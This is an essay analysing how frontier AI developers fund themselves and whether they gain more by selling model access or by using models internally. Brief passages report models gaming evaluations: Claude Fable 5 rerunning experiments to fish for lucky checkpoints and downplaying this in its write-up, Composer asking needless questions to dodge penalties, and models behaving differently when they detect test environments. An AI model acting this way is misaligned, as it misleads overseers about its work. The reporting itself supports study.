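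Alphabet spends far more than that. It put $51.4 billion into property and equipment in those three months, $12.2 billion more than Google Services earned. Its businesses brought in $42.3 billion in cash, so free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was −$9.1 billion. In *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, Gerut (2026) reports −$5.9 billion for the previous quarter. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares, more than enough to cover the gap. In June it had announced a share sale of $84.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic raised by going public.

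Part of the deficit reflects cash that Alphabet will get back. By Rijo's figures, $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory, including Google's own AI chips, which it has begun to sell as complete systems. Without those items, Alphabet would have had $59.7 billion of operating cash and a surplus of more than $8 billion.

The surplus wouldn't have lasted. To meet its plan for 2026, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of the year. Gerut reports that the company expects about $300 billion of capital spending in 2027. Its operations bring in about $170 billion a year at the pace of January to September 2026. Unless that rises sharply, lenders and shareholders will have to supply the remaining $130 billion. They have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after the October results, partly because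 growth in search revenue had slowed from 19% at the start of the year to 12%. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, wrote that Alphabet was now paying for AI with shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

This limits building for everyone much more than it limits research. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Ashkenazi told analysts in February that most of the year's capital spending would go to compute for Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, and to meeting demand from cloud customers. In March she said the cloud business would get half, or just over half, of Alphabet's machine-learning compute for the year. DeepMind shares the rest with Search, YouTube, the Gemini app and the self-driving company Waymo, so research must get well under half.

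Ashkenazi also described how Alphabet decides what to build. It adds up the demand from its own teams and from customers, works out how much compute that requires, and then estimates what each use will earn. If the customers disappeared, the same method would give a much smaller number. The company would save money and lose capacity that it could otherwise switch to research in an emergency. (She called the ability to move compute to where it is needed "incredibly important".)

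Alphabet couldn't quickly stop selling access in any case. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that the company has committed to $924.4 billion of purchases, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and has signed another $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that have not yet begun. Its customers have contracted to pay it $567.7 billion. To honour its own contracts, Alphabet needs to keep most of those customers.

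Google's advertising profits depend on people continuing to search with Google, and many of those people now expect an AI to answer. Investors already worry that AI will take business away from ordinary search. If Google kept its best model in-house while a rival offered the public a better model than Google did, Google might lose the advertising income that was supposed to fund the unreleased model. It could probably get by for a while with an older model in Search, but that would still be external deployment, even if nobody paid to use it, and rivals could collect the model's answers.

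### Meta has almost no access to sell

Meta is a cleaner test of cross-subsidy than Alphabet because it has no large cloud business. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Even if all the rest came from selling access to AI, which it surely didn't, Meta would lose less than 3% of its revenue by stopping.

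Meta has less money to spare than Alphabet. Capital spending in the quarter was $34.9 billion, and free cash flow fell to −$2.1 billion, from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Based on Gerut's account of the results, lawsuits also appear to have contributed to the fall. Meta recorded a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over harm to teenagers. Without the charge, its operating profit would have been $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion. On the day of the results, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case, and it plans to appeal. Meta is moving money from its virtual reality division to AI and creating a new class of shares.

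Of the leading companies, Meta is the best placed to keep a model to itself without losing sales. Yet it launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, to the public a week before those results. A company funded by advertising wants people to spend time in its apps, and a good AI gives them a reason to. Cross-subsidy means it doesn't have to charge for the model, but it still needs users.

### Investors who will wait

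Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a laboratory funded by investors who are willing to wait for a return. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross to work on a safe superintelligence without the distraction of revenue targets or products. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that by July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion, and investors valued it at $32 billion. It had released no notable models or research papers.

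That month the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake. Neither company disclosed the price, but SSI announced that the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Bloomberg put the deal at several billion dollars, and Globes put it at about $5 billion (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). Globes expects SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's processors, so Nvidia may get much of it back, which would give it a reason to be patient that ordinary investors would not have.

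According to the same article, some of SSI's investors were growing impatient and wanted to see progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said in late August that SSI would launch its first language model within days. SSI does not seem to have publicly released one by early December.

SSI has attracted money despite selling nothing for more than two years. That counts against a strict reading of the claim that a developer must sell access to pay for its next system. But the claim is about staying at the frontier, and outsiders can't tell whether SSI is there because they have no model to test.

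SSI's resources make a general lead unlikely. If Nvidia's $5 billion comes on top of the $7 billion, the total of $12 billion would pay Anthropic's costs, at the autumn rate, for less than 11 weeks. Alphabet spends as much on property and equipment in about three weeks. But SSI has only a little over 50 employees, so it can survive on far less than either company, and with a modest computer it could make $12 billion last for many years.

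A tenfold rise in compute in one year is faster than the leaders have managed, but SSI is starting from a small base. If it had a hundredth of a leader's compute and the leader tripled its own that year, SSI would end up with about a thirtieth. If the leader kept tripling its compute every year, SSI would need almost three more tenfold rises to catch up, each costing roughly ten times as much as the one before.

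SSI's best chance is an idea that makes compute matter less. Globes reports speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after training, by changing its own parameters as it reads. Today's models mostly can't do that. The evidence is an anonymous model and the opinions of unnamed experts, so it deserves little weight. Even if SSI has found such a method, other laboratories may soon discover it independently.

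Relying on investors can also leak information, because a company with no customers usually has to show investors something to persuade them to fund it. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia invested after SSI gave it rare access to its secret research. Nvidia supplies chips to SSI's competitors, and Alphabet, another SSI investor, is one of those competitors. Presumably SSI has agreements about what they may do with the information. Gross, SSI's former chief executive, left in 2025 to join Meta's AI laboratory.

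### Who could hold a lead?

A payer can stay level with the leaders only until the bill outgrows its income. If the bill multiplies by g each year, then

*Years = ln(most it can pay per year ÷ bill today) ÷ ln(g)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take Anthropic's $58 billion as today's bill and assume that the payer's income stays as it is.

| Payer | Most it can pay per year | If the bill doubles yearly | If the bill triples yearly |
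|---|---|---|---|
| United States, at Apollo's peak share of output | $128 billion | 14 months | 9 months |
| United States, at a quarter of its defence budget | $250 billion | 25 months | 16 months |
| Alphabet, with all the profit of Google Services | $157 billion | 17 months | 11 months |
| Meta, with all its profit before the settlement charge | $92 billion | 8 months | 5 months |
| SSI, with everything it has raised | $12 billion, once | Already too little | Already too little |

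The ceilings are rough, and both companies could raise theirs by borrowing, but a higher ceiling adds little time when the bill triples every year. Alphabet's ceiling is 70% higher than Meta's, yet Alphabet would reach it only six months later. When costs grow this fast, even a very rich payer with a fixed income soon falls behind one whose income grows too. Companies that sell access have had growing income, at least during the boom of 2026.

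Costs can't keep tripling for long, because the sellers would also run out of money. Three more years of tripling would take them from $58 billion to almost $1.6 trillion, about 5% of US output. Once the growth slows, a government is in a much better position. If the cost settled at $128 billion a year, the United States could pay it indefinitely and would have no investors to satisfy. A government would therefore struggle to fund a short, fast race but is well placed to fund a long, slow one, provided it doesn't lose interest as the United States did with Apollo.

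In a short race, Alphabet looks better placed than any government, since it already has the chips, the researchers and a large income from other businesses. Unlike Anthropic, it could also stop selling access to its models and keep renting out chips. Google Cloud made an operating profit of about $11 billion in the third quarter, part of it from customers who run their own software or train their own models on Google's machines and learn nothing about Google's best model by doing so.

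Alphabet's cloud customers would still get its compute, and some of them, including Anthropic, are rivals. Renting them chips would help the same competitors Alphabet was trying to slow by withholding its model. If it refused to rent to them, it would have to find other customers for a very large number of data centres, or pay for them out of advertising revenue.

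## Can a developer gain more by using its system than by selling it?

Advertising, taxes and patient investors all bring in money from outside the AI. A developer could also make money by using its best system itself, for instance to trade shares or design drugs. Or it could use the system to build the next one, which earns nothing at first but might be worth more later. Inventors faced the same choice between selling and using long before AI, and economists have a fairly clear account of when each is more profitable.

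### Why know-how is hard to sell

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why secrets are hard to sell in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers can't tell what a secret is worth until they have heard it, and by then they have no reason to pay. A buyer who pays can also pass the secret on at almost no cost. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, an inventor can keep a monopoly only by using the information personally. He doubted that this would earn much, because other people might be better able to use it.

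Selling access to an AI model avoids the first difficulty, because a customer can try the model for a few dollars and find out how good it is without learning how to build it. The second difficulty remains to the extent that customers can distill the model.

David Teece, in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), asked why inventors often earn less from their inventions than latecomers do. One of his cases was the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and brought to the United States in 1973. Hospitals wanted it, but EMI had little experience of selling and servicing complicated medical equipment, while General Electric had plenty. EMI lost its market lead within six years and had left the business two years later. Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the "complementary assets", the other things a customer needs with it,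 such as factories, a sales force or a repair service.

An AI company owns few such assets in most industries. It has no banking licence and has never run a clinical trial. Teece's theory therefore suggests selling to banks and drug companies, or partnering with them. AI research is different because the developer already has the chips, researchers and code.

### The Chamberlens' forceps

For more than a century, four generations of the Chamberlen family charged for delivering babies with obstetric forceps and kept the instrument secret. Their clients included queens. William Chamberlen, a French Protestant, fled to England in 1569, and one of his sons, probably Peter the elder, invented the forceps, a pair of curved blades that can grip the head of a baby stuck in the birth canal. Other practitioners usually had to pull the child out with hooks, which killed it. By traditional accounts,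 the Chamberlens arrived with a gilded chest, blindfolded the mother and sent everyone else out of the room.

Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris in 1670 and ran into Arrow's problem. The obstetrician François Mauriceau wanted to see the method work first, and offered him a patient whose pelvis was so deformed that Mauriceau thought delivery impossible. Chamberlen tried for three hours and failed. The woman died soon afterwards, and Chamberlen found no buyer. When he later translated Mauriceau's textbook, he apologised in the preface for not revealing his method, and explained that his father and brothers still made their living from it.

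The Chamberlen family could charge a lot but couldn't serve many people. England had roughly 150,000 births a year, and four Chamberlens attending 300 each would have reached less than 1% of them. By the 1730s other English practitioners were using forceps and describing them in print. An AI company that uses its own system is less limited in how many people it can serve, because it can run thousands of copies, but it still needs staff, licences and customers in every business it enters.

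### A fund closed to outsiders

The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies has done the same with trading methods. Its Medallion fund started in 1988, stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the last outsiders' money by the end of 2005. *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, puts the fund's average return at 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and its total trading profit at more than $100 billion.

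Renaissance has kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out profits instead of reinvesting them all, because a larger fund would earn less. Its purchases would push prices up before it had finished buying. Suppose a tiny fund would return 80%, and the return falls by 4 percentage points for every billion dollars invested. With $10 billion, the fund earns 40%, or $4 billion. With $15 billion, it earns 20%, or $3 billion.

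Since 2005 the firm has also offered outsiders separate, weaker funds that use other strategies. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76%, while the largest of these funds lost about 20%. Whitfill expects AI companies to do much the same, keeping their best model for themselves and selling a weaker one.

Medallion is among the most profitable trading secrets known, but its profits are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, which would cover Anthropic's expenses for about six weeks at their autumn 2026 rate.

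### Trading with a private model

Marcus Abramovitch nevertheless expects AI companies to go into trading. The May 2026 essay *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that the companies can't cut costs without falling behind and can't raise prices much, because cheaper competitors distill their models and catch up within 6 to 12 months. They could instead start their own businesses or partner with existing firms, and keep the best models for those. Many of their employees used to work at trading firms, and language models can already read news and earnings reports for clues about prices.

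The important step in the argument concerns what happens when several firms have the same advantage. Suppose a model can tell from a company's announcement which way its shares will move. A firm that has the model to itself can buy before the price rises. Two firms with the same model bid against each other, and the price goes up before either has bought much. Abramovitch takes the total value of an advantage to be inversely proportional to the number of firms that hold it. If it is worth V to one firm, then

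*Total for n firms = V ÷ n, and each firm gets V ÷ n²*

This drop is steeper than in ordinary industries. In the Cournot model, a textbook account of competition in which identical firms each decide how much to produce, n firms together earn 4n/(n + 1)² times a monopolist's profit.

| Firms with the advantage | Total under Abramovitch's rule | Each firm's share | Total in the Cournot model |
|---|---|---|---|
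| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 89 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 33 |

A developer that used the model alone would gain 100. If it sold the model to ten trading firms, it would get only 10, even if it collected all their gains in fees. It would also do better to license the model to a single firm than to open it to everyone. Such a license would be a very restricted release, and the firm would provide the trading desk that the developer lacks.

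The trading market is too small to replace sales, though. Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year and the largest firms' at up to $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year by the end of October. Serving customers cost roughly 15% of that, leaving about $68 billion. Anthropic would have to earn more than the world's most successful trading firm to break even on a switch to trading, and it would also have to pay traders, exchanges and lenders.

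Events have also weakened Abramovitch's premise that investors would fund only about one more round of losses. Anthropic's operations have since begun to bring in more cash than they use, and its share sale raised about $79 billion. The evidence that companies are already moving this way is thin. It includes a rumour that SSI trades with its own model and Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology company that might help it discover drugs. The purchase is a sensible way to acquire complementary assets, but it doesn't show that Anthropic means to stop selling Claude.

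### Selling products instead of the model

Software is a larger market, and AI companies are already in it. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the Big Technology article about AI too valuable to sell, thinks falling prices will push them further into it. Chinese open-weight models and Google, Meta and SpaceX, which can worry less about profit, have expanded the race from one or two laboratories to perhaps five to seven. Kantrowitz expects the price of raw access to fall and the profit to move to whoever owns the best products or the compute that runs them, which is Teece's argument applied to AI.

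If AI developers will end up competing on products anyway, they gain more from a narrow lead by building products with their best model than by selling access to it. Kantrowitz thinks established software firms would find it hard to respond because they have old products and rigid organisations. But if those firms can rent the same model, they can build the same products. Anthropic already sells Claude Code and Claude Design, and OpenAI has built its coding tool, Codex, into ChatGPT.

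How much secrecy a product preserves depends on what its users see. A program that prepares tax returns shows the customer only the finished return, so a rival would learn little from it. Coding assistants, the most profitable products of 2026, show their work all day to people who can record it, which makes them almost as easy to distill as the models themselves.

Sam Altman has rejected hoarding OpenAI's best AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview that Big Technology quotes, and he called concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". He described much the same aim in July 2026, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, and in August he warned again about control by a handful of companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He has been consistent,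 but so far his principles haven't required him to act against OpenAI's interests, because the company needs its customers' money. The two would conflict only if OpenAI had a model worth much more in-house than on the market.

### When own use beats fees

Suppose there are 100 markets, and in each of them an AI model could add $2 billion of value a year. If the developer sells access, it collects a tenth of that value in fees, or $20 billion. If it keeps the model, it can enter only five markets, but there it keeps 60% of the value after paying for staff and licences, or $6 billion. Selling wins easily. In general, using the model wins when

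*m × s × e > N × f*

where m is the number of markets the developer can enter, s the share of value it keeps there, e how many times more the advantage is worth when nobody else has it, N the number of markets it could sell to, and f the share it collects in fees. The table changes one number at a time. All of them are invented.

| | Fees from selling | Profit from own use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 billion | $6 billion |
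| Competition cuts fees from 10% to 2% | $4 billion | $6 billion |
| The advantage is worth five times as much if exclusive | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| The developer can enter 20 markets | $20 billion | $24 billion |

Kantrowitz's argument is about the falling fee, and Abramovitch's is about exclusivity. Both can be right in some industries, but a developer rarely has to choose between using its system and selling access to it. In the starting case, a developer could enter its five markets, sell access in the other 95 and earn $25 billion, more than it would earn by doing only one of the two.

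To do that, the developer has to keep customers from using the model in the five markets it has reserved for itself. A contract can forbid customers from using the model to trade shares, but a general model can't detect what a bank does with its answers. If the ban fails, the developer can still sell everyone an older model. Ending sales altogether makes sense only if selling even the older model would cost the developer more in lost advantage than it earned in fees.

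### The objection from broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think N is enormous. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs across the economy. They are disputing a common view that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research, and they point out that three of the five benefits Dario Amodei listed in a well-known essay are kinds of research. Most work isn't research, and research and development has accounted for only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity. The rest came from other sources, including more and better equipment. If they are right, no single company could enter all the businesses where AI would create value.

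They also doubt that a company could automate research first and everything else later. Besides reasoning, a researcher has to carry out long projects, keep track of a great deal of information, and work with images and machines as well as text. An AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth more in total than research.

The historical share can support the opposite conclusion, because the United States spends only about 3.5% of its output on research. If that produces a fifth of productivity growth, research is a very good investment. A company also cares about the value it can keep, which may be a small part of what it creates. If five developers sell equally good models for office work, competition will pass most of the benefit to their customers. A company could earn more from a smaller advantage that no other company has.

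The order of events matters most for a developer, because it doesn't have to choose permanently between using AI for research and selling it to the rest of the economy. It could use its best model to build a better one, then sell the better one. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where the value will come from, a company might still gain by withholding its best model for a year or two first. That gain depends on AI being useful in research well before it can replace researchers entirely.

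### Can AI do research on its own?

Two tests from 2026 found that it couldn't, at least with the models of that summer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. For each question, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credits for experiments, and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

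Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times and never accepted one, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their usage budget unused.

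The test can't establish a success rate because it used only two papers and the judges knew that an AI had written the answers. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recently published one in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

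GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain when both methods had equal training time, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. A more generous comparison, which ignores how much Sol's method slowed training, puts its share at 35%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

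The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included SDPO. These models did better but still fell short of the published result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. A company that replaced its researchers with many copies of these models would have made little progress, and people would have had to check every claim.

### How much faster does it make the researchers?

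A developer can gain from using its own AI system without replacing its researchers. AISI's *Technical primer*, a November 2026 overview from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes AI agents writing code, fixing infrastructure and running experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The useful measure of the developer's gain is how much more those people get done.

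Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated this from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Eight times the code isn't eight times the research. If people spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and code output rose by a factor M, then a standard economic formula gives

*Researcher speed-up = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8*

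with half the time spent on coding. The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are poor substitutes for each other. In that case, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, and AI must have made the coding itself even faster to produce eight times as much. The bigger worry is that AI writes longer programs for the same job. If its code is 1.83 times as long, the speed-up falls to about 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5.

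People's own estimates run higher. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside the company knew what the question was or how long people had spent answering it. METR also had good reason to be cautious about such estimates, because programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

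From August to October 2026, a small METR team took a much closer look, reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate that Tadepalli disputes.

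The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The faster trend is visible when unreleased models are included. Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. In the private version of the report, it estimated a speed-up just below twofold and considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

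Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the reason, which was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The difficulty resembles the one Arrow described, since Anthropic can't fully prove how well its methods work without giving some of them away. The removal suggests that the company considers its knowledge of how to do research with AI worth protecting even while it sells the AI.

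A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people involved. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the whole. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that:

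*2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times*

Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's rests on a chain of assumptions and the staff's is the kind of self-report that METR's programmers got wrong. Kwa's lower figure came from a different method and an earlier period.

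### What a developer gains by keeping the model

A developer that sells its trading model reduces its own trading profits, but one that sells a model for AI research keeps the full benefit to its own researchers. Anthropic doubled its research pace while selling access to millions of people. Selling access to such a model still harms the developer because rivals can use it too and customers take up chips.

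*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR trial, gives an idea of the first effect. Participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Comparing two models suits this question better than comparing AI with no AI, because a rival that can't buy the best model will use the next best.

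Suppose, then, that a leader had kept Fable 5 to itself and its rival had nothing better than Opus 4.6. If the same advantage held for all research, the formula that combines labour and compute gives

*1.8^0.55 ≈ 1.38*

With equal compute, the leader would move 38% faster than the rival, and its lead would grow by about 3.3 months a year. This gain is substantial but probably an overestimate. AI helps most on tasks with a clear score, such as reducing a program's running time, and Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest on tasks without one. The gain would disappear if another company sold the rival a model as good as Fable 5.

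The case for taking chips away from customers is weaker. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for serving customers brought in about $6.80. Half of that was left after serving costs, staff and other expenses, so it could pay for about $3.40 of research compute. A developer that moves a dollar's worth of chips from customers to research gains a dollar of research compute now and gives up more than three dollars of it later. (These are averages. The least profitable customers bring in less, and it would make sense to cut them off first.)

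The exchange works only if the developer can buy more chips, which may take a year or more to arrive. Stopping sales to free up chips therefore makes sense if research this year is worth more than three times as much as research next year. That assumption would be absurd for most companies, but less so for one that takes Cotra's simplest extrapolation seriously. In that extrapolation, the speed-up compounds and produces superintelligence within a year, so chips that arrive after that would be too late to help.

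## What besides money does a developer lose when it stops selling?

A developer that stops selling its best system no longer learns from that system's users, who can then spend their money elsewhere. In the simple pace model, the lost learning slows the leader down, and the users' spending elsewhere speeds up its rivals.

### Learning by using

Airlines keep getting better at running an aircraft long after its designers have finished. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978) calculates that the cost of flying one seat for one mile fell by 6.1% a year on the 1930s Boeing 247, and by 8.7% a year on the Boeing 707 jet in its first five years. Manufacturers cautiously ask for frequent overhauls of an untried engine. Once airlines learn from experience which parts wear out, they can run the engine for longer between overhauls.

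The economist Nathan Rosenberg called this "learning by using", to distinguish it from "learning by doing", which happens in the factory as workers get faster at making the product. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) cites his example of a jet engine that cost only 30% as much to maintain after ten years in use.

The lessons can come from serious failures, and rivals may learn them without failing themselves. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. After two crashed because of metal fatigue, airlines stopped flying Comets until a few months before the larger and faster Boeing 707 arrived. By then every manufacturer knew about the fatigue problem.

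Von Hippel and Tyre studied how such faults are discovered by following two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built to assemble circuit boards in its own factories. Factory staff found 27 problems serious enough to fix, and 22 of them surprised both the designers and the users. One machine relied on a camera that the designers had tested only on green boards, and the camera sometimes failed on pale yellow ones.

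In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed, and in ten of those the designers had it. For example, they knew the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape to avoid the rules on hazardous materials, so they missed that parts slid sideways on the paste. The other seven problems arose later, when people in the factories changed what they were doing or wanted something new. More realistic tests might have caught the first 15 problems but could hardly have caught these seven.

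This is fairly encouraging for a developer that wants to keep its system in-house. The machines never left the company, but internal use still exposed their faults, and most of the mismatches that existed at the start showed up within a month. However, the machines were meant to work in those factories, whereas an AI company's staff do only a few of the jobs its customers do.

If a fault appears in a share p of tasks, the chance of meeting it at least once in n tasks is

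*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a fault affects one coding task in 100,000, and the developer's staff and AI agents give the model 100,000 coding tasks a day. They have a 63% chance of encountering the fault on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. But if the fault appears only when a hospital uses the model to write discharge letters, no amount of coding will reveal it. The developer can accept that if it wants the model only for AI research, but not if it hopes to sell the model to hospitals later.

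### What users teach AI models

Developers still improve their models mostly without users. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual methods as training on human-written examples and on simulated tasks with checkable answers. A deployed model is used for a wide variety of real work but, according to the paper, learns nothing from it. Some companies have begun using that work to improve their models.

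Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published some of the clearest figures. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. According to ZenML, the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers saw far fewer bad ones.

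Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. daily.dev reports that the company collects billions of tokens from real use and can ship a retrained version every five hours. With this method, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but frequent retraining could add to them. Composer also learned some bad habits, such as asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that might be penalized. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished job instead of a single edit.

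A later version, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own coding test, against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reports that the company started from the same open-weight model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rather than training from scratch. A company with many users can therefore get close to the frontier in one kind of work by starting from an open-weight model. It is hard to say how much the users contributed, because Cursor also trained on more simulated tasks.

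Users' written replies are a less obvious source of training data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a version of SDPO, the training technique that Epoch AI had asked AI models to match. It takes three things from each exchange: the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). Suppose the answer is a recipe with butter, and the user replies, "I told you I'm vegan." With that reply in view, the model gives "butter" a lower probability than before. Training then moves

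*p(y | x) towards p(y | x, o)*

so that the model is less likely to make the same mistake when it hasn't seen the complaint. Nobody has to grade the answer. Trained this way on real conversations, models followed instructions better without losing other abilities. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains on reasoning tasks too, with a different method.

The SDPO experiment used conversations from WildChat, a public collection, so a developer without customers could have run the same training. Old conversations are less useful than new ones in one respect, because they contain complaints about the mistakes of older models.

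AI agents could also stand in for users, but the researcher Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in it. Agents built on the same model would probably also miss the same mistakes it does.

### Does more data keep a company ahead?

Even if users' data improves a model, a leader with more of it might not stay ahead for long. The random error in an estimate from n independent examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a company with four times as much data as its rival has half the error. If their errors are 1% and 2% now, they will be 0.1% and 0.2% once both companies have a hundred times as much data, and few customers would notice the difference.

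Economists have tested whether more data improves older services. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari et al., 2019) found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as a product's sales history grew longer, but not as Amazon added more products to the same category. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that search results got worse when search engines shortened how long they kept records of people's searches.

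Klein and colleagues (2022) found in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* that a small search engine could match Google on popular searches, and that less popular ones explained the overall difference in quality. If AI is similar, a developer needs few customers to improve a model at common tasks like writing a polite email, but a great many to improve it at fixing rare software faults. The comparison is loose, because a language model can work out a reasonable answer to a question nobody has asked before, while a search engine depends more on what earlier users clicked.

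User data can't have been decisive in the early competition between chatbots. OpenAI took the lead with far fewer users of any kind than Google, which already had billions of search users.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google presented a conversational model called Meena in 2020 and later renamed it LaMDA. Its creators wanted to offer the public a limited version and build the model into products such as search, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Android Police summarised. Google kept it mostly in-house.

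Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's staff asked whether their company had missed its chance. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to be cautious because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Noam Shazeer, who had worked on Google's model, later said that Google held back because it didn't believe a chatbot would attract enough people to justify the risk. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have drawn people away from Google's search advertising.

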